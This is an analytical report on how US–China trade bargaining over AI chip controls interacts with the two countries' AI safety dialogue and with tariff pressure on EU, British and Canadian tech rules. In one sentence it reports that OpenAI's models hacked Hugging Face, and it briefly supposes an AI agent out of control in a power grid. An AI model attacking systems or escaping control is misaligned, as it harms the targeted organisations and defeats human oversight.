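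Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that the administration was divided over how to regulate sales of advanced chips abroad. The Treasury, whose secretary had called the H20 a negotiating chip, helped write the new restriction, so the split was not simply between trade and security officials. Trump then lobbied Nvidia to bring back Huang, one of the best-known supporters of selling advanced chips to China, and the company reinstated him on November 23.

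Foreign governments draw conclusions from disagreements within the US government. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official now at Georgetown University, told The Straits Times that Huang's return was "a huge victory" for the Chinese because it showed them that Trump believed in technology exports whatever others in Washington wanted. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said that Beijing recognised the "different practices" of different American agencies and was waiting patiently for the United States to decide.

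When a government is divided, others judging its commitment to a restriction have to ask who could lift it and what that person wants, not how sincere the government as a whole is. The 2025 concessions and Trump's support for Huang would lead Beijing to take its requests to the president. Some members of Congress have responded with bills to limit his discretion.

### China threatens, then extends the truce

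China objected the day after the rule appeared. Its commerce ministry said it would take countermeasures if the United States persisted, and that the rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two leaders (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The ministry also asked for talks (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026). A foreign ministry spokesperson called the restrictions coercion (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026).

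It is unclear whether the United States had broken its word. In the White House text of November 2025, it did not promise to refrain from new export controls, and it kept the affiliates rule suspended. But the new rule, like the affiliates rule, works by tracing who owns a company, so China could argue that the United States was using it to restore restrictions it had agreed to pause. Trump's remarks in 2025 leave open the possibility that the leaders also made private promises about chips, which outsiders could not check.

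China's suspension of the minerals ban was due to end on November 27. This gave Beijing an unusually easy way to retaliate, since it could let the suspension lapse without announcing anything. Instead, on November 24, the commerce ministry extended the suspension to January 10. Shortly afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines announced an order for 50 Boeing aircraft, which helped meet a pledge from a summit in May.

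Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China was "compartmentalising" the chip dispute by keeping it separate from the truce, while retaining a "re-escalation switch" in case the next American measure went further. On this account, China wanted to keep the benefits of the truce and postpone its response. Wilder thought Beijing had probably planned the extension before Huang's return but might have announced it early to send Trump a message. The Straits Times found no evidence that the extension or the aircraft order was connected with Huang.

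China had an excuse to abandon the package but decided that it was worth keeping, as Soviet leaders had done with their own package before the Moscow summit of 1972. Xi also had domestic reasons for wanting calm, with a Communist Party leadership congress due in 2027. The extension lasted less than seven weeks, so China kept its threat.

### Did bargaining destroy the controls' credibility?

The argument that bargaining damaged US credibility is strong for the measures that Washington actually traded. In 2023 Raimondo said that the United States did not negotiate over national security, and two years later her successor described putting a chip "in the trade deal". The H20 control lasted three months and the affiliates rule about six weeks. In the earlier example, selling a restriction cut an observer's belief that it was sincere from 70% to 23%. Bessent's remarks about bargaining chips would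 lower that figure further. They also made official denials less credible, since he had cited the H20 restriction to Congress as proof of firmness only a month before the administration gave it up.

That conclusion does not apply to every chip control. Trump kept Blackwell chips out of his 2025 discussion with Xi, and after four years the United States still required a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's lawyers see a clear long-term trend towards wider controls since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". Chinese companies also planned to rent large amounts of compute abroad, which suggests that they did not expect unrestricted access to advanced chips at home soon.

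Counting the rules in force can make the controls look firmer than they are, because a licence requirement remains in force whether officials refuse every application or approve 750,000 chips. The approval of the H200 changed what China could buy without abolishing the requirement. A foreign government would therefore learn more from licensing decisions than from the regulations.

The new rule of November 2026 is the best evidence against the idea that every export control was negotiable. The administration risked a trade truce that it valued, in the week of a presidential visit, and officials were preparing for Chinese retaliation. A government interested only in good relations would have waited. But a government might tighten controls before a summit to have a concession to offer there. The Huang scandal and the election defeat are a third possible explanation, which has little to do with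 China. The timing alone is not enough to distinguish between these motives.

Events over the winter should help observers judge whether the rule is meant to protect security. The truce expires on January 10, 2027, and data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until about February 17 to obtain a licence. If the United States softens the rule in return for more soybean purchases or another year of rare earth supplies, observers will have good reason to group it with the H20 control. If it extends the truce, enforces the February deadline and refuses most applications, they should find its claim to be protecting security more credible. It could also extend the truce and quietly approve most applications, and observers would then detect the concession mainly from the number of chips that Chinese companies were still renting.

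## The US–China talks on AI safety and their place beside the trade talks

American and Chinese officials held their first official talks on the dangers of AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024, while they were also bargaining over chips. The White House and the State Department led the American delegation, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese one. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the meeting "failed to deliver meaningful progress". The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, whereas China sent foreign policy specialists. Afterwards the Chinese foreign ministry publicly objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry, so it had come at least partly to discuss those restrictions.

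Six months later, in Lima, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement. The promise was easy to make, since neither government was known to be planning to give up that control, and it came with no means of verification.

The Geneva talks had no second round. aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes a two-year freeze in direct engagement on AI safety. Neither government publicly broke off the talks. A new American administration took office in January 2025, and a tariff war occupied both countries that spring.

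### Dialogues that Beijing has suspended

China has suspended other talks with the United States over disputes about Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. After Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on climate change, illegal drugs, crime and the return of migrants. The two countries resumed climate talks after Biden and Xi met that November, but senior military contacts resumed only after another summit a year later. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control, after only one round, over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

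None of these talks was about Taiwan. Beijing regards such visits and sales as breaches of American promises about the island, so the suspensions come close to enforcement linkage, although Washington denies breaking any promise. In both years Beijing suspended talks on subjects that the United States was keen to discuss and left most commercial ties alone. China loses little by stopping a dialogue that the other side wants more, and it can restart the dialogue whenever relations improve.

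The AI talks are exposed to the same treatment if they matter mainly to Washington, and less so if Chinese leaders want them for their own reasons.

### Beijing, May 2026

In April 2026, the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack capabilities. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials first suspected hype, or a pretext for restricting China's access. They then began to worry that American companies would build such tools and keep them from China, leaving Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure exposed. Lee thinks this gives China a real incentive to agree on rules about misuse and crisis communication.

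Relations were otherwise poor. Around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing in May, a White House memo accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

The White House's text from that summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, farm goods, rare earths and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. China's foreign ministry announced on May 19 that the two leaders had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue about it (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

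Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). He also ranked the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the three most important achievements of the visit, aisafetychina reports.

Neither the White House text nor the Chinese announcement contains an AI safety pact or mentions a signature, although some newsletters reported that Trump and Xi had signed such a pact in May. The Chinese announcement records only an agreement to talk. Chow (2026) notes in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the two governments had still announced few details in July.

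### New York and Washington, September 2026

The AI talks began as part of a trade meeting. On September 20, Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's chief trade negotiator, met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the economic agenda and says in its last sentence that the teams also discussed AI. Bessent called the meeting a "very successful engagement with the Chinese on trade and AI" (Mueller, *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*, 2026).

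China's commerce ministry announced on September 24 that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue, presumably meaning the first since the May agreement. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. That same morning Trump wrote that he wanted to leave "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI, "exactly where it is". He claimed that China agreed and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts this with Xi's call at the White House a few hours later to keep AI under human control.

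The summit nevertheless produced the firmest written result so far. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists an AI dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), contains nearly the same commitments. The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

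More seriously, Berkowitz points out that it remained unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. That summer, for example, OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive told the UN Security Council that the safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team from using them for defence, so it used an open Chinese model instead. Neither text settles whether Washington should have alerted Beijing to such an incident.

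On September 28, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called communication with the United States through the AI dialogue and other channels "integral to the vision" of a constructive relationship (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). The remark was friendly, but it would also give Beijing a ready explanation for ending the dialogue if it decided the relationship was no longer constructive.

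### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech on November 10, before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19. In Xinhua's Chinese-language account, Xi calls for closer coordination to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump lists farm products, energy and superintelligence as areas for cooperation. The account does not mention model testing or a session of the AI dialogue. Its passage on AI directly follows one on cooperation on drugs, migrants and telecom fraud. Beijing had suspended cooperation on drugs and migrants in 2022. The account also includes a warning about Taiwan.

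BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to set up "minimum guardrails", but does not list them. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into its definition. He had been reluctant in September to add any guardrails, so he may have changed his mind, or the phrase may just be a new name for the dialogue and the incident channel.

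A day later, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, and he counted this among the trip's major achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

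The three versions are different commitments. If a commander ordered an attack and sent drones that choose their own targets, that would break the first version and perhaps the second, but not the third, because a human launched the operation. No written statement released after the talks contains any of the three, so outsiders cannot tell which one Xi accepted, if any. Both governments did put the Lima statement in writing, though it covered only nuclear weapons.

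An unwritten understanding between two leaders can still restrain them, and a private promise may be easier to give than a public one. But such a promise would be hard to pass on to their successors. A later US president would have only Bessent's interview to go by, and a Chinese government that found the promise inconvenient could deny having made it.

### The same two negotiators

Formally, the two governments have kept AI separate from most of their trade business. CFR's *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* observes that the Board of Trade deals with "non-sensitive goods", a phrase that seems to leave AI, advanced chips and export controls "outside the room". But largely the same officials handle both subjects. Bessent and He led the trade talks and handled AI at the same meeting in New York, and He also attended the Shenzhen summit. Bessent was due to chair the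 American side of the Board of Investment, and his department helped write the chip rule of November 2026.

This arrangement need not mean that Washington regards AI safety as a trade matter, because the Treasury had its own reason to discuss incidents with China. The Carnegie Endowment notes Bessent's earlier warning that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale.

Giving both AI safety and trade to senior economic officials has clear advantages. The Geneva delegations included experts and diplomats but produced little. In September 2026 Bessent proposed an incident channel and the two leaders accepted one within a week, although Trump was publicly dismissing new guardrails at the time. A less senior official might not have kept the job after contradicting the president in this way. Bessent and He cannot replace the engineers needed to compare testing methods, but they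 can get their leaders to approve a meeting between those engineers.

Trade also gives the officials a reason to meet again. After Geneva, nothing obliged the two governments to arrange a second AI session, but in 2026 the trade talks provided a date and a delegation. According to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on November 13. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December.

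Joining the AI talks to the trade talks might protect the AI talks from a dispute over Taiwan, since Beijing did not suspend trade talks in 2022 or 2024. But trade talks can break down for other reasons. Suppose the AI talks would face a 15% chance each year of suspension over Taiwan if held separately, and a 5% chance if joined to the trade talks. Joining them would then make the AI talks safer only if the yearly chance of a trade breakdown that also stops the AI talks is below about 10.5%. The trade truce nearly collapsed in the autumn of 2025, so the actual chance may be higher.

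The other danger is that AI safety measures become concessions. Suppose an incident channel would bring each government a net benefit of 2 units a year. Both should accept it immediately. But if Chinese negotiators think Washington would relax a chip rule worth 5 units to China to get the channel, they gain by seeming reluctant, because a year's delay loses them only 2. Russia had a similar incentive to delay ratifying the Kyoto Protocol while it negotiated with the EU. An American negotiator could likewise hold back information about model testing until China bought more soybeans.

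The temptation to give ground on AI safety in return for a trade deal exists even when different officials handle the two subjects, since a president can always combine them. It is stronger when one negotiator must deliver results on both, because that person can easily offer a concession on AI safety if the trade talks are about to end without a deal.

### Containment or a way to get chips

Many Chinese commentators suspect that American talk of safety is a way to hold China back. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He wanted cooperation with China on pacing, but also wanted the United States to keep limiting China's chip purchases. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the essay "packed with containment provisions"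 and a "Cold War playbook".

Amodei was not speaking for Trump, who opposed stricter regulation of AI. Still, a Chinese official could reasonably ask why a country that considers AI too dangerous to develop quickly is so determined to stay ahead. In a related warning, Pakistan's foreign minister told the UN Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of an AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July.

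American defenders of the talks sometimes reinforce these suspicions. Jeannette Chu, who used to handle export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, argued that dialogue lets Washington see where China is going with AI and where it has succeeded or failed. According to Chow, she also spoke of understanding Chinese vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. That argument may persuade a sceptical member of Congress, but it makes the talks less appealing to Beijing.

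The United States suspects that China wants the dialogue as a way to loosen chip controls. China's complaint after Geneva supports this suspicion, and Roytburg lists looser controls among Xi's main requests at the September summit. In October the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two countries should "not only guard against risks but also engage in cooperation" on global rules and standards (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). An American official worried about chips could hear "cooperation" as a request for technology, though Wang did not ask for any.

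Both suspicions can be partly correct without making the talks pointless. A government may want better chips and also want to be told if a rival's AI agent gets out of control in a power grid. Observers learn what a government values from what it gives up, according to the theory described earlier, and neither government has yet given up much for AI safety.

### What outsiders can test

The commitments of 2026 are too thin for anyone to judge whether the two countries are complying.

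| Commitment | Where it appears | What would count as a breach |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | September texts of both governments | Failing to meet |
| Incident channel | September texts of both governments | Unclear without a definition of an incident |
| Exchanges on testing models | Bessent's speech of November 10 | Nothing, since he described only an expectation |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Press report from Shenzhen | Unknown |
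| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's interview of November 20 | Depends on which of his versions applies |

Only the first of these is easy to check, and a government could satisfy it by sending officials who only read prepared statements. Outsiders might never learn whether either side had used the incident channel, because both may prefer to keep a serious accident secret. The texts mention no inspections and no limits on what either country may build.

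It may be unfair to expect more from the talks so soon. In an Associated Press article carried by ABC News before the September summit, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University said that a formal agreement might be almost impossible, and that Trump and Xi needed only to create political space by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. By November, the talks had done fairly well against that standard. But success in opening a dialogue gives little evidence about whether either side would keep a promise that required it to give something up.

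There is no good evidence yet that either country has exchanged concessions on AI safety for concessions on trade. The September list puts the incident channel two items after a $30 billion tariff arrangement, but summits cover unrelated business, and the list's next item is a pair of pandas for Atlanta's zoo. In 2025 the commerce secretary said that the H20 chip was part of a deal for magnets. No official has described the AI dialogue that way, and Bessent said competition over AI would not affect the military understanding.

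Washington released a chip rule three days before the Shenzhen summit, which gave China a good excuse to drop the subject of AI safety. Xi raised it anyway, which counts somewhat against the American suspicion that China wanted the AI talks only as a way to get chips. However, he gave up nothing by raising it, and China also kept the trade truce in place, so the AI talks have not had to continue without the trade talks.

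## Domestic AI and digital rules under tariff pressure: the EU, Britain and Canada

The United States has also used trade to press its allies over their domestic rules for technology companies. According to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026), President Trump issued a memorandum in February 2025 threatening investigations and tariffs against countries whose taxes or regulations discriminated against American companies. The European Union was the most obvious target. Its Digital Markets Act stops the largest platforms from favouring their own services, its Digital Services Act covers harmful and illegal content online, and its AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and regulates others.

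### What the EU promised in August 2025

The European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025) sets out a trade deal between the two sides. The United States would charge a tariff of 15% on most European goods, and the EU would abolish its tariffs on American industrial goods. Both promised to "address unjustified digital trade barriers". The only European measure named under that heading is network usage fees, which telecoms companies wanted to charge the heaviest users of their networks. The EU confirmed that it would not adopt them. The statement does not mention the AI Act or the two laws on platforms.

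The drafters were much more specific about other laws. The EU promised to propose changes to the civil liability rules in its supply-chain law, which makes large companies answerable for harm done by their suppliers. It also promised flexibility on its carbon border charge. If the EU had agreed to weaken the AI Act, it could have included that promise too, though it might have preferred to keep such an embarrassing promise private.

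The statement mentions AI mainly as a product to be purchased. The EU intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to align its technology security requirements with American ones. The United States would try to ease the chip exports once those requirements were in place.

The framework is not legally binding (GMF, 2025), but Washington has treated its wording as a set of promises. In August 2026 it urged the EU to ease its supply-chain laws, arguing that the bloc had pledged not to let them hamper trade (CNA, *US raises pressure on EU to 'deliver' on non-tariff trade commitments*, 2026). The framework contains no similar pledge about the AI Act.

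### Fines and threats after the deal

Two weeks after the joint statement, the EU fined Google $3.5 billion over its advertising business. Trump threatened an investigation under Section 301 of the 1974 Trade Act, which allows tariffs against foreign practices Washington considers unfair (The Washington Times, 2025). The US Trade Representative's office later named European companies that might face fees or restrictions in return, including the software company SAP and the French AI developer Mistral, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*.

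By April 2026 American officials were discussing the Digital Markets Act with the Commission "really for the first time ever", according to the trade representative, Jamieson Greer (quoted in ITIF, *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies*, 2026). In June, a day after the EU ratified the trade deal, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on any country that taxed American technology companies' digital services (Stan, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*, 2026).

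On July 23 the Commission fined Google another €890 million, this time under the Digital Markets Act. Greer replied that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire" and that the EU was putting stable trade at risk (USTR, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty*, 2026). Trump announced a Section 301 investigation the next day. He could not act on it immediately because the Supreme Court had struck down his biggest tariffs (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026) and a new investigation would take months (Transport Topics, *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine*).

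European governments then considered another measure of the kind Trump had objected to. In November 2026 António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, proposed a 3% tax on large companies' digital revenue. The Commission expected it to raise about €5.9 billion a year, according to The Next Web's *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services* (2026). The Commission's president said the tax had "broad support" (The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (2026)), but the summit ended without a budget agreement.

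*'Tide is turning'* (Chapman, 2026) summarises a Politico report in which diplomats said many countries had become less wary of a clash with Trump, partly because his party had lost the midterm elections. One diplomat asked, "They aren't letting up, so what do we have to lose?"

The American approach has a flaw, because a threat works only if giving way removes it. Suppose a tariff would cost a country 10, and the United States is certain to impose it if the country keeps a rule. If there is still a 70% chance of the tariff after the country drops the rule, dropping it saves only 3 on average, so a government that values the rule at 4 will keep it.

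### The AI Act's new timetable

The most contested part of the AI Act covers "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications, marking exams and assessing loans. Those rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them in a package called the Digital Omnibus (Euronews (2025)).

The European Parliament and national ministers adopted an amended version in June 2026, according to Leaseurope. The EU published it on July 24, the same day Trump announced his investigation, and it took effect on July 27 (Cooley).

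| Rule | Original start | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and lending | August 2026 | December 2027 at the latest | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products such as lifts and toys | August 2027 | August 2028 at the latest | August 2, 2028 |
| Watermarks on AI-generated content | August 2026 | February 2027 | December 2, 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without consent | None | None | December 2, 2026 |

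The law delays parts of the Act but also gives the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcing it (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)). Parliament and ministers cut two months from the Commission's proposed delay for watermarks (SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*). Companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, and the delay for high-risk uses does not apply to them. Those duties matter more for preventing the large-scale accidents that a compute agreement would target.

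### Did American pressure cause the delay?

A delay made practical sense because companies were supposed to rely on technical standards that turn the Act's general requirements into working procedures, and those standards were late. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives this as part of the reasoning behind the postponement. The Commission's proposal would have let the high-risk rules start earlier if the standards were ready, and no later than the dates in the table. That design makes more sense as a response to late standards than as a way to satisfy Washington, which had little reason to care when European technical committees finished their work.

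European companies had also asked for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus and Mistral, called for a two-year pause, which the Commission publicly refused. In September Mario Draghi, who had written the EU's main report on its weak competitiveness, also called for a pause in the high-risk rules. In November the Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months.

The Commission agreed the trade deal after refusing to delay the AI Act and before proposing a delay, so the timing also fits the theory that American pressure changed its mind. In November 2025 a senior EU official told the Financial Times that Brussels had been discussing adjustments to the act with the Trump administration. American officials therefore had a chance to ask for the delay, and the Commission may have hoped it would improve relations.

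But delaying the high-risk rules would have been a strange concession to Washington, because American officials complained most loudly about fines, platform rules and digital taxes, and the Commission kept imposing fines. The high-risk rules apply to European banks, employers and manufacturers as well as American developers. Greer issued his angry statement the day before the EU published the delay, and he gave the EU no credit for it. Late standards and European lobbying would probably have produced a delay without any tariff threat, although American pressure may have made it longer or helped its supporters inside the Commission. The Commission's internal papers from July to November 2025 would show how often officials raised the trade deal when they discussed the Act.

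### Canada gives up a tax

The connection is much clearer in Canada. Its digital services tax took 3% of large companies' revenue from Canadian users. The first payments, covering revenue back to 2022, were due on June 30, 2025. On June 27 Trump broke off trade talks because of the tax. Two days later Canada announced that it would cancel the tax in anticipation of a trade agreement, and the talks resumed.

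Canada dropped its digital tax in return for trade talks, but the talks did not protect it for long. In August 2025 the United States raised its tariff on many Canadian goods to 35%, and in October Trump broke off the talks again. By November 2026 Washington had imposed further tariffs aimed at Canada and had neither left nor extended its trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, according to Lowe (2026), in *Notes from Washington (and other trade-related irritations)*. Other governments that Washington asks to drop a digital tax can see that Canada got little for dropping its own.

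A tax is easier to bargain away than a safety rule because its value is easier to estimate. Canada could compare the revenue it would give up with the cost of losing trade, but nobody can estimate as precisely how many accidents a testing requirement might prevent. Canada's decision to drop its tax therefore shows that a tariff threat can lead a government to abandon a law aimed at technology companies, but it is only weak evidence that a government would give up an AI safety rule in the same way.

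### Britain's technology deal and its missing AI bill

In September 2025 Britain and the United States signed an informal agreement to cooperate on AI, quantum technology and nuclear energy. Technology companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside it. Kirkwood explains that the deal soon stalled because the two governments disagreed about American farm products, online safety rules and Britain's digital services tax. None of these disputes was about AI safety. Talks restarted in early 2026, but the two governments still disagreed about the tax and online safety.

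Britain kept its digital services tax, a 2% charge on revenue from services such as search engines and social media. The previous prime minister, Keir Starmer, had nearly cut it in return for lower tariffs. In August 2026 Andy Burnham's government said it was willing to discuss the tax. Politico reported that Britain would replace it only once a global system was in place.

The planned AI bill is harder to assess. Labour promised in 2024 to put binding rules on the companies developing the most powerful models, but has repeatedly put off the legislation. In February 2025, Labour sources told The Guardian that ministers had delayed the bill partly to align with the Trump administration. That report is the best evidence of a connection, but it predates the technology agreement by seven months and does not describe an American demand. Ministers seem to have adjusted their plans to what they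 expected the administration to want.

They have since given other reasons. At the Labour Party conference in September 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) called this an overstatement. By December the government wanted international agreement first and planned to seek it while chairing the G20 group of large economies in 2027 (*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, Business Quarter, 2026). The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models (*Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*, Constantin, 2026).

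Reynolds's argument does not depend on tariffs, because American companies could withhold their models from Britain to avoid its rules even if the US government did not object to those rules. A country that relies on foreign AI has this problem whatever happens in its trade talks.

However, Britain has not entirely given up on regulation. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government proposed a clause in a cyber security bill that would give it broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The government would be unlikely to propose this if it had promised Washington to leave American developers alone.

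### Who gains from relaxing a rule, and who can stop it

Tariffs imposed over technology rules would mostly hurt exporters outside the technology sector, as a trade specialist points out in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (冯, 2026). These exporters have a strong reason to lobby against a rule that does not affect them directly. Suppose a tariff would cost 200 companies €10 million each, or €2 billion in total, and relaxing a safety rule to avoid it would cause expected harm of €3 billion, spread over 450 million people. Each person would lose less than €7, so few would campaign to keep the rule, even though the public as a whole would lose more than the exporters gained.

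The imbalance is worse when the harm is delayed. If the harm comes ten years later and the government gives each year 0.8 times the weight of the year before, it will count that €3 billion as only about €320 million. By contrast, the ban on AI-generated intimate images had the advantage of addressing a harm that was already happening and whose victims were easy to identify. Legislators added it to a law whose main purpose was to give companies more time.

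Legislation slows down a trade of this kind. To delay the AI Act, the Commission needed about eight months and the agreement of Parliament and national governments, which changed its proposal. Canada's tax was also a law, passed by its parliament a year earlier, but the government could stop collecting the money before parliament repealed it. Putting a rule into law therefore doesn't secure it if the government can stop enforcing it. The Commission could also please Washington without a vote, by opening fewer cases or imposing smaller fines.

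Courts help protect enforcement from trade pressure once a case has begun. Google recently lost its appeal against a $4.5 billion European fine over its Android system, and the Commission would find it hard to return the money as a trade concession. But judges can do much less when a regulator quietly decides not to open an investigation.

Requiring several institutions to agree makes existing rules hard to repeal, but it also makes new ones easy to block. Washington would need to persuade a majority in the European Parliament and most national governments to repeal the AI Act. It needs only one of the 27 governments to block the proposed digital tax, which requires unanimous approval, and Ireland and Malta already oppose it. Britain's AI bill has even less protection, since ministers can drop it without a vote in Parliament.

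## Which designs protect a commitment from linkage

British ministers could shelve their AI bill without a vote, but the European Commission needed Parliament and most national governments to agree before it could delay the AI Act. The earlier cases also differ in whether the executive needed others' agreement to drop or delay a commitment.

| Commitment | What governments linked it to | Who could relax it | What happened to the limits | What happened to verification |
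|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT limits | Vietnam, Berlin, later Afghanistan | Either government | Both sides largely kept them until 1986 | Satellites kept watching |
| Jackson–Vanik trade penalty | Emigration | President year by year, Congress for good | Congress kept it for Russia until 2012 | None agreed |
| INF Treaty | Missile defence, until Gorbachev dropped the link | Either government | Both destroyed their missiles; the US left in 2019 | Inspectors did their work |
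| New START | War in Ukraine | Either government | Both said they kept them until expiry | Russia stopped inspections |
| Iran nuclear deal | Missiles and regional conduct, after signing | US president alone | Iran kept them for a year after the US left, then broke them in steps | Iran cut it back from 2021 |
| Montreal Protocol | Trade in the banned chemicals | Members together | Members kept and tightened them | Countries reported data |
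| Kyoto Protocol (Russia) | WTO membership | Russia, by refusing a new target | Russia met its target without cuts, then took no other | Countries reported emissions |
| US H20 and affiliates rules | Rare earths | US executive alone | Washington relaxed both within months | None agreed |
| Canada's digital tax | Trade talks | Canadian government | Canada dropped it | Not relevant |
| EU rules on high-risk AI | Possibly American trade pressure | Parliament and national governments | The EU delayed them by 16 months | The AI Office gained powers |

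When one government's executive could act alone, it often did so quickly, as with the chip rules and Canada's tax. But either superpower could have abandoned the SALT limits just as quickly, and neither did for years because both still wanted them. Institutions matter most once a government starts to consider what it could get in exchange for a commitment. Eight designs might restrain it at that point, and most agreements combine several.

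### Narrow scope

A dispute over one subject does not breach an agreement that covers only another. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal was limited in this way, and governments that agreed on little else could still accept it.

Because the Iran nuclear deal was narrow, it offered nothing to people whose main complaint about Iran was its missiles. New START was just as narrow, yet Russia still linked it to Ukraine. A narrow scope defines what counts as a breach, but it does not stop a government from linking the agreement to other issues.

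### Separate negotiators and independent agencies

Governments can also assign each issue to a different official. As in Spagnolo's model of delegation, an official who controls only one issue faces only the temptation on that issue. A negotiator responsible only for AI incidents cannot offer to drop a reporting rule to rescue a soybean deal.

A president can easily overrule a national agency. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the chip rule of November 2026, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Spagnolo's remedy was to require parliament to approve any change to an agency's mandate.

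International agencies have more protection. Wasil and colleagues describe how the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, divides control among its members. Its board has 35 seats, of which 13 go to countries with advanced nuclear technology and the rest to countries elected for two years. The board chooses the director general by a two-thirds majority, and the full membership must approve the choice. One government would therefore struggle to secure a favourable report with a trade concession, or to punish an unfavourable one. The agency kept confirming Iran's compliance even after the American withdrawal.

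Its reports did not save the deal, because the agency can inspect and report but cannot punish. It can refer a case to the UN Security Council, where governments can bargain again. Separation also makes progress in negotiations harder, as the specialists in Geneva achieved much less than Bessent did while he was also running the trade talks.

### Putting a restriction into law

American export law leaves most decisions about chips to the executive. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, but Congress has delegated much of its control over exports (Khawam 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can impose or lift most controls by regulation. The act also exempts these decisions from the usual public comment requirements and from most court review.

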